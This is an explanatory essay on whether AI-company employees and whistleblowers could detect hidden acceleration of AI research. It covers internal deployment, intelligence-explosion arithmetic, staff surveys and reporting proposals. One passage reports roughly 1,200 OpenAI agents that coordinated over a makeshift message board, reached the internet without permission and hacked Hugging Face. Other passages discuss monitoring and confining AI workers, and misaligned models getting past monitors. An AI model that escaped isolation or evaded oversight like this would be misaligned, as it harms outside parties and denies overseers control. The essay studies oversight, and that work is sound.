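# Employees and whistleblowers as the main channel for detecting hidden AI acceleration

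## What hidden acceleration is and who could see it

Hidden acceleration is a large increase in the speed of a company's artificial intelligence (AI) progress that outsiders do not know about. The idea applies to the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI systems and now use them to help build their successors. Outsiders mostly judge such a firm's speed by the products it sells and the data centres it builds. If its own models took over much of the research, the firm could progress far faster for months without either changing. Its current and former employees and contractors would be the most likely to notice.

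### How research could speed up out of sight

AI research automation means AI systems doing research and engineering work that staff used to do, such as writing code or monitoring a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data). It is well under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Progress varies by task. According to OpenAI figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks unaided, complete 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of coding tasks for the software that serves finished models.

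Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or instead of public release. The fullest early account is Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025). It suggests that a model used only in-house might have fewer safeguards than one on sale, undergo less testing, and have permission to read and change the company's own code. According to the report, outsiders had little evidence either way. One of its few hard facts is that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The report gives two reasons to expect longer gaps. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, a lab's scarcest labour, may earn more in-house than on the market, and selling it would give rivals the same help.

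Their definition covers only models that nobody outside the lab can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this leaves out publicly sold models that also do sensitive work inside the lab. This matters for hidden acceleration because a company could speed up its research with a publicly known model and keep only its internal use of that model private.

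The most extreme form of hidden acceleration would be a software-only intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without much more computing hardware. The loop starts when a company runs many copies of a capable model on chips it already has, and the copies find a way to train or run models with less computation. The same chips can then support more copies, or more capable ones, which work on the next improvement.

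A company can run that cycle without ordering new chips, so outsiders lose one of the signs they rely on. The cycle doesn't technically require customers or an announcement either. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Stix and colleagues concluded that an explosion of this kind might give outsiders no visible warning.

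Whether the loop would speed up or slow down depends on what researchers call r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If A is efficiency and E is total effort, A grows as E^r. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to A, since more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same machines. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^(r−1). As research effort accumulates, this growth rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1.

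Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited and the model is simplified. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly 50%.

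The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the strength of this objection depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra computing. If the two work only in fixed proportions, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that models would have to do more research per chip as well as a larger share of research tasks, because otherwise the fixed stock of chips would only be spread more thinly. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing limits mixed and the question open.

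A company can speed up a great deal without an explosion, though. Stix and colleagues offered a rough calculation. Algorithms already improve about threefold a year, so a model can match last year's performance with a third of the training computation. If automation raised the yearly factor to nine, a year of progress at the old rate would take six months, because the square root of nine is three. They call this a tripling of the rate, but progress would be only twice as fast. Tripling the speed would require a yearly factor of 27, which would fit a year of the old progress into four months. A lab could speed up that much and then level off without outsiders noticing.

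### Three separate secrets

A company might hide that a model exists, how fast its research is moving, or what that speed implies. People often treat these as the same thing, but a person can know one without knowing the others.

The existence of a model is the easiest fact to know and pass on. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

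Judging the pace of AI progress requires measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the company's internal measurements of perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki (2026) explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision took some thought because the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the post that the curve had steepened sharply during 2026. The company attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Anyone could have known that OpenAI was releasing better models that year, but the shape of the curve was private until the company published it.

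Even people who have the numbers can be unsure what the pace of progress implies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent months examining Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR added that much of the evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

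Outside readers then disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI performs much worse on real research tasks than popular forecasts assume. An employee's report that "we have doubled our speed" is therefore not enough on its own to establish how worried people should be.

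### Company L

Company L is a hypothetical company with 3,000 staff, 400 of whom see the research results. Its models now do most of the research, and work that used to take a year takes four months. It has no release planned and has not clearly broken any law.

The informed group is the staff who know enough to recognise that a hidden acceleration is under way. It includes at most these 400 people, and its actual size depends on how the things they each see fit together.

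An engineer who maintains the company's data systems works with the new model all day, so she knows it exists. She also knows that her own output has jumped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar jump among Anthropic's engineers, to an average of eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. But code is only an input, so she may never see whether the extra code has produced better models, and she is probably not among the 400.

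The person who leads a training run has the best view of how fast AI development is moving. They can compare this month's learning curve with last month's, and they have a fair idea of whose ideas produced the difference. For example, Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It also reports that some of them described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with the company's coding assistant. However, a lead knows their own stage of the work and may know little about the others.

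Whoever allocates computing power at Company L sees chips move away from customers and from experiments run by people towards research run by agents. Charnock and colleagues regard such shifts as a sign of how quickly a lab is automating its research. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect figures on how labs allocate computing power, because nobody can estimate r well without them. The allocator may see the shift before it has produced any results, but cannot tell from the allocation records whether the agents are making discoveries or wasting money.

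A safety evaluator tests what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, so his work bears most directly on whether the models are dangerous. He would notice large jumps between versions but not see what caused them, and he sees only the models that reach him. Stix and colleagues could not establish whether companies test in-house models as carefully as public ones. Because Company L plans no release, it has less reason to send him its newest model.

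The executive has a summary of the whole effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of what such a summary contains: how much staff use agents and what that costs, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and a score for overall capability. An executive at Company L would have these figures and also know that no release is coming, which the other four might only suspect. The executive also decides how much of this information anyone else gets.

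A lab chooses who can use a new model. Stix and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which the model is open to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a few leaders. For security, they recommend tiered access based on need and possibly on clearance, but they concede that limiting access to a small group can weaken accountability. A lab that followed this advice to protect its models from theft would also reduce the number of people who could raise an alarm about them.

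But the habit of sharing results at work can spread knowledge beyond the people whose jobs require it. Free Press Journal recounts Pachocki's description of a model that, after an upgrade, began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another in a single thread on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anyone reading the thread could see that something had changed, whatever their job. If Company L's staff share results as freely, its allocator and its evaluator may know far more than their roles suggest.

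### How the knowledge gets out

A company can disclose information itself, either voluntarily, as in Pachocki's post, or under legal pressure. Cotra notes that Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a firm files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify which facts about the models to include.

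A company can also invite outsiders in and still control what they publish. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Company L isn't selling shares or launching a product, so it has fewer occasions to say anything.

An internal report goes from an employee to a manager, a safety team or the board. The information leaves the company only if someone who receives it passes it on to outsiders or changes course in a way outsiders can see.

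The three remaining routes do not depend on the company's consent. They are disclosing information to an authority, leaking it and resigning publicly, and they are easy to confuse.

Whistleblowing is reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Company L's evaluator would be whistleblowing if he sent his test results to a government office responsible for AI safety or made a formal complaint to the company's board. Since Company L has not clearly broken any law, the evaluator would be reporting a danger rather than a crime, which strongly affects whether the law protects him.

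Leaking is passing confidential information to the press or other outsiders without permission. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources for her article about the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies answered through spokespeople. Readers learned that the models existed and that insiders were afraid of them, but got no measurement of pace that they could check. A leak can also be an attempt to blow the whistle, for instance if the training-run lead gave his curves to a newspaper hoping that a legislator would read them.

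Public dissent is open disagreement, usually under one's own name, and it need not reveal any secret. Suppose the allocator at Company L resigned and wrote that the firm was moving too fast for its safety work to keep up, without giving figures or mentioning the model. She would have kept every promise of confidentiality. Outsiders would learn that a well-placed person was alarmed, but not that progress had tripled.

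## Three views of how far staff can be relied on

Leaks, reports to an authority and public resignations all depend on an employee who knows something and decides to act. People who study AI companies disagree about how far outsiders can rely on employees to do so. Some regard staff as the best early warning of hidden acceleration that outsiders could have. Others would keep whistleblowers as a backstop and rely mainly on legally required reports, audits and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access to a company's models, records and staff). A few think staff can warn outsiders today but will lose that ability as AI systems take over the research.

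### Staff as the best early warning

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The argument below also includes points from later writers.

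1. The decisive evidence is inside the company. The signatories say that AI companies know a great deal about their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak duties to share it. Research also leaves few traces outside. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.
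2. Staff know what the evidence means. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks.
3. Many people have to know. A sharp acceleration takes a great deal of money, computing and work, so hundreds of employees would notice it.
4. Some of them will be frightened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, includes protection for whistleblowers partly on the ground that people working on a forbidden project may themselves fear the result.
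5. A bigger secret is therefore harder to keep, because more people know it and each has a stronger reason to speak.

The proposed treaty also relies on deterrence. A company that expects someone to reveal a secret project may decide not to start one. This effect would be hard to measure, because there would be no project to find.

Bullock and Arnold expect whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however strong the government's other powers become. They point to securities trading, which is heavily regulated but where the US Securities and Exchange Commission has still awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The example suggests that insiders know things that regulators miss even when regulators can demand records. It is a weaker guide to hidden acceleration because, unlike those informants, staff at the hypothetical Company L would have no breach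 of the law to report and no prospect of a share of the penalty.

In effect, the signatories argued that staff would be the best early warning if companies stopped punishing them for giving it. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from taking concerns to anyone but the companies themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts. Some feared retaliation. The signatories asked companies to stop silencing concerns about risk with non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the company. They also wanted an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and freedom to go public if that route failed.

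### Staff as a backstop to required reporting

The researchers who favour reporting rules and audits argue that outsiders need more than one employee can give them, though for the most part they do not argue against whistleblowers. Their argument has five steps when applied to hidden acceleration.

1. Each employee sees only a part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, with whistleblowers as one of them, and lists as a difficulty that staff may have too little information to report a violation.
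2. Motives are mixed. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that most of the whistleblowers they studied had moral reasons, often alongside others. Bullock and Arnold, who support whistleblower laws, warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.
3. Confidentiality protects some things worth protecting, so a disclosure without permission can do harm as well as good.
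4. Recognising an acceleration takes regular, comparable figures, and an employee who speaks out once cannot supply them.
5. A law can require every company to report such figures on a schedule, and outsiders can check them, without anyone having to risk a career.

Chan and colleagues want governments to collect figures on computing power, and also to track the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, because these two measures could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, find that companies now disclose such information sporadically, each using its own metrics. They want a US government centre for AI standards to quickly write a minimum reporting standard that would begin with how far AI agents have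 taken over reviewing work and making decisions.

Reports are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues, who propose one every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, admit that outsiders without access to a company's models would struggle to confirm what it wrote. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could return to the written record if a claim later proved false. This offers little reassurance about hidden acceleration, because a company that is hiding its speed has a strong reason to understate it, and the record matters only if somebody, most likely an employee, can show that it is wrong.

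Several supporters of disclosure want whistleblower protections as well for this reason. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that labs publish their policies on internal use and strengthen whistleblower protections, so the public can be confident that labs follow those policies. Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a possible "force multiplier" for other AI rules. In testimony to the US Senate, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee who had signed the open letter, asked for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency.

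Requiring companies to report figures would also make employees' partial knowledge more useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors interview employees and ask them to check a company's declarations against what they know. The person who allocates chips at Company L could contradict a false statement about chips without understanding the rest of the research.

### A channel that fails when it is most needed

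The most pessimistic case comes mainly from two essays. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, written in 2025, deals with how a company might hide an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, deals with who would be left to judge the dangers. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, also signed the 2024 letter. His worry is about a later stage, when whistleblowers may have become too few and too easy to ignore. Together the essays support this argument:

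1. AI systems will do most of the research, so a small team will be able to direct it.
2. A company can control what AI workers pass on far more tightly than it can control people.
3. Leaders will have strong reasons to hide a large acceleration. They will use compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person's knowledge to what their own task requires.
4. The informed group will therefore shrink just as the danger grows.
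5. Outsiders may not believe the few who speak, or may treat them as traitors.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* first sets out the argument that an explosion would be hard to hide, because it would take substantial resources, hundreds of staff would know about it, and AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. It responds in a section titled "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs", which imagines a North Korean researcher on an extremely secret military project. The project's leaders might confine her to a facility for years, question her with a polygraph, monitor her conversations and feed her false news. Such measures are expensive and make people less productive, but they would be cheap to apply to AI systems. A company can already confine its models, record all their inputs and outputs, and erase their memories.

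A lab that wanted secrecy could replace many researchers, especially junior ones, with AI workers, and move the displaced staff to other teams so that a wave of departures didn't arouse suspicion. It could use AI systems to monitor all internal computer use, and keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. It could also separate its teams without slowing them much, because an AI assistant could give employees the specific information they needed while they knew little about the company's overall progress.

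One reviewer doubted that labs would override their employees' wishes or reorganise so readily. The author thought this reasonable but not decisive if senior leaders were determined. A more serious problem is the assumption that AI workers will do as their owners want. The author qualifies this in a footnote, saying a company would have to be able to check that they were really doing their tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a recent case in which a company could not rely on its agents to do so. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents that break out like this could reveal a secret project without any whistleblower.

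A secret explosion would also need money and chips. The author estimates the cost at between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case, and notes that energy companies financed a $54 billion gas project themselves. A lab could raise money by continuing to sell weaker models, or by giving a few finance firms limited access to better ones. It would mostly use chips it already had, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs research agents. An outsider could in principle calculate that a company had far more computing power than its products needed, but would have to know how much each product used.

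The author does not answer two other objections in detail. Training might depend on constant contact with customers, which would force a company to release an up-to-date model. Foreign spies might also discover the project, which would give a government less reason to insist on secrecy. The author concludes that a secret explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

Even an employee who spoke up might achieve little. The author imagines a researcher announcing online that the explosion has begun, and expects the public to dismiss it as hype, though a report of real harm might have more effect. Commenters suggested that a company could spread false leaks until people stopped believing true ones, and that a whistleblower would need proof, such as research logs or internal papers. The author then became slightly more optimistic that insiders could make a credible claim. The author advised staff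 to work out in advance what they would need to see and whom they would contact.

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expects leaders to wait longer once they have AGI, for fear that the public will turn against them, competitors will race harder, or a government will shut them down. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would investigate whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

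He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. The project settled this internally with calculations. He thinks an AGI project would have arguments with equally high stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

Kokotajlo expects such a company to bring in the White House. If it hadn't told the president about the project, a whistleblower might alarm him into closing it. If it had already asked for his help in keeping the technology from China, his first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The White House could then help to suppress or discredit the warning, and Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of government could stop the project without the president's approval. Required reporting has a similar problem, because a confidential report to the executive branch might reach only officials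 who already sided with the company.

His remedies therefore depend heavily on the public. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached a set score on agreed tests, it would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using. It would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering people, and let staff criticise it publicly without prior approval.

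Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because news of a breakthrough would make rivals race. He now believes they will race about as hard regardless, and that the Chinese government will probably find out even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Foreign spies might therefore learn of an acceleration while no one in the United States who could object knows about it.

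He accepts that publicity would help some bad actors, but he expects leaders to exaggerate this drawback and thinks the benefit of far wider scrutiny of the safety case would outweigh it. He is more confident about the danger than about any particular remedy. He concedes that secrecy might fail if AGI had to learn from millions of customer interactions.

He proposes requiring disclosure and giving staff freedom to speak, but companies and governments would have to adopt both measures while enough people still understood the research. Pistillo and colleagues also see a need for urgency because, once AI agents set research priorities, even the people who remain may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing.

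### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies have reasons for secrecy other than hiding a danger. Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, list many of these reasons to respond to them.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for confidentiality. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors well before a release, and a description of how a company uses its models could expose its working methods. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. He distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other private information such as internal discussions. By that distinction, the fact that Company L's research has tripled in speed is confidential but not a trade secret, because a rival could not build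 anything with that fact alone.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies might speed up their own research if they learned that a competitor had moved much of its computing power to internal use. Kokotajlo replies that everyone is already racing, but this is a judgement about motives, and there are no measurements in the essay to support it.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. A description of a company's monitoring systems, or of the tests they failed, could help thieves or misaligned models get past them. Misaligned models are those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and asks labs to disclose their policies rather than everything about their models.

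The remaining argument is that a company can more easily investigate a concern, correct a mistaken one and fix a real fault if staff raise it inside first. The signatories of the 2024 letter agreed that staff should begin with an anonymous process wherever an adequate one exists. *Call on AI Companies*, a post from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, warns that when internal systems fail, companies miss the chance to address problems early. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports a related argument, that publishing internal whistleblowing policies lets staff know they have options before they go to regulators or the media. Charnock and colleagues also note that a company might examine its own practices less closely if it had to publish unflattering findings.

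Their general answer is to match the detail to the audience, giving summaries to the public and showing sensitive material to regulators and auditors in confidence. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* similarly argues that lawmakers can design protections that avoid violating trade secrets. These arrangements protect trade secrets and security well, but they do less to protect a company's reputation, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

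The manageability argument does not fully cover a case like Company L. Reporting internally first helps when leaders do not know about a problem or have not understood it. Company L's executive would learn nothing new from an internal report about the pace of research, but might from one about a safety fault.

### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on five questions.

1. Can staff tell that research is speeding up? The case for relying on them assumes that many would recognise an acceleration, while supporters of required reporting expect most to see only fragments.
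2. Do the people who can tell speak? Past leaks from AI companies bear on this, as does the record of insiders in other fields.
3. How do equity and the law affect that choice? Equity means shares or similar stakes that staff hold in the company. It gives them something to lose, and the law protects some reports but not others.
4. How far, and how fast, does the informed group shrink as AI systems take over research? If hundreds of people still have to understand the work, the two essays are too pessimistic.
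5. Would anyone believe a warning and act on it in time? If a company compresses years of progress into months, a warning that takes months to confirm could come too late.

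## Whether staff can tell that research is speeding up

Staff are close to the internal evidence that Anthropic says is needed to show how much AI models speed up AI development. But they first notice a change in their own work, which can speed up far more than the company's progress does.

### Faster work and faster progress

An employee who says that research has sped up may mean that she gets more done, that useful results arrive more often, or that the company's models improve faster on the same amount of computing power. Only the last of these would point towards a software-only intelligence explosion, and few employees can see it directly.

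Suppose that Company L, a year before its research tripled in speed, works in rounds of 18 days. Engineers spend six days writing the code for a large experiment, which then takes 12 days to get chips and run. They write other code while they wait. The company then gives them an AI agent that doubles their coding speed. Their output of code doubles, but a round only shortens to 15 days, because the experiment still takes 12. If each round improves the models by the same amount as before, progress is 18/15, or 1.2, times as fast. Even an agent that wrote code instantly could only cut the round to 12 days, making progress 1.5 times as fast.

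A 20% speed-up is modest. If algorithms were improving threefold a year, it would raise that to about 3.7-fold, because 3^1.2 is roughly 3.7.

Agents might use the engineers' spare hours to run small tests that need few chips, producing 50% more research results each month. The models would still improve only 20% faster if their main gains depended on the large experiments.

Amdahl's law holds that the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic ran into this limit when its models began to write code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. It warned that the overall pace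 of research would probably not keep up with such figures.

At this stage the engineer who maintains Company L's data systems would have the strongest impression that research is speeding up, but the weakest evidence, because she sees little beyond her own doubled output. The training-run lead would find that three months of work had produced about as much progress as 3.6 months at the old rate. One good idea or one lucky run could also explain that gain of about two and a half weeks.

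If AI were speeding up research, the person who allocates chips would see a longer queue for them, because engineers would finish their code sooner, and he might conclude that research was stuck. The safety evaluator would receive a comparable new model every five months instead of every six and might not notice. The executive would have charts showing a steep rise in agent use but little change in the rate of capability improvement, and could find support in them for concluding either that research was speeding up or that it wasn't.

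A year later, progress really has tripled. The engineer may feel much as she did before, since her output had already jumped. The training-run lead would see as much progress in four months as a year used to bring, which is too much to put down to luck. If the company still sent its new models to the evaluator, he would receive comparable ones every two months.

### Felt speed and measured speed

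METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's pace, ran the best-known test of whether people can judge their own speed with AI. Between February and June 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two of work, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

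Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, overestimating its help by about 40 percentage points.

That result, from 16 people using early-2025 software, is out of date as a measure of AI tools. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

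METR did not trust these figures either, for a reason relevant to staff at AI companies. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It concluded that the true speed-up was likely larger than it had measured, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how large.

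Developers seem to know something about where AI helps, though they judged the direction of its effect better than the size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

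METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about AI's effect on their work. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become to their team (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording.

METR expected this kind of gap because people use a fast tool for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would once have taken days, so she feels much faster, but it matters little to her project.

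Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though METR says they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may dominate the sample.

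AI tools probably save time now, though they once slowed people down. It is unknown whether people still misjudge the effect as badly. METR knew of only one study, the trial from early 2025, that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people on the same measure.

### How companies already use staff judgement

Anthropic has used staff opinion as evidence in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, included an "internal model use survey" answered by fewer than 20 people, all heavy users. At the median, they reported that the model had doubled their productivity, and a few very high answers pulled the mean above threefold.

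Anthropic relied more heavily on its staff survey for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its tests of whether a model could do AI research unaided were no longer informative because models scored near the maximum, so the company judged whether Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly from the opinions of 16 staff. The fullest account is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

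The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic then messaged them, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question that way. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

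METR also objected to the survey's framing. The introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the heading above the key question described capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and METR thought staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

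The five may have been wrong. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. Follow-up questions are a sensible way to clear up a misunderstanding. But the same procedure would turn a correct early warning into a unanimous all-clear, and if a company kept its model in-house, outsiders would have no record of public use to check that all-clear against.

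The question was also too narrow to detect a hidden acceleration. METR pointed out that AI systems might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an answer option as low as 1%, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms were becoming.

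Anthropic got a larger sample for Claude Mythos Preview by polling 130 people on Slack. Charnock and colleagues cite a mean productivity gain of four times from that poll. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count the time saved on every task they now do, including those they would have skipped without AI. If so, the fourfold gain would include time saved on optional work such as building dashboards.

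In July, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* criticized this reliance on opinion, saying that the tests of autonomous research were still uninformative and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". By then, though, companies were starting to collect figures as well as opinions.

### Measuring what the agents do

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence came largely from usage records. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices.

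These numbers measure activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents also needed human help at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI said its findings fitted the impression of many staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it published no figure for that acceleration.

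Anthropic followed on 17 September with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

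Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that AI systems may be unreliable at rating the work of AI systems.

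Five days later, by contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

Both statements can be true, because the index tracks who does the work and the system card addresses how fast the models improve. If Anthropic's shares of work were also shares of time, tasks followed one after another, and Claude did the 26% it leads instantly, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the old speed, Claude would also have to provide a speedup of about 60% on the roughly 64% of work where it only collaborates. The index does not show whether it does. Two employees could therefore honestly disagree about whether there has been a revolution, if one had watched the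 share Claude leads rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months and the other had seen the capability figures.

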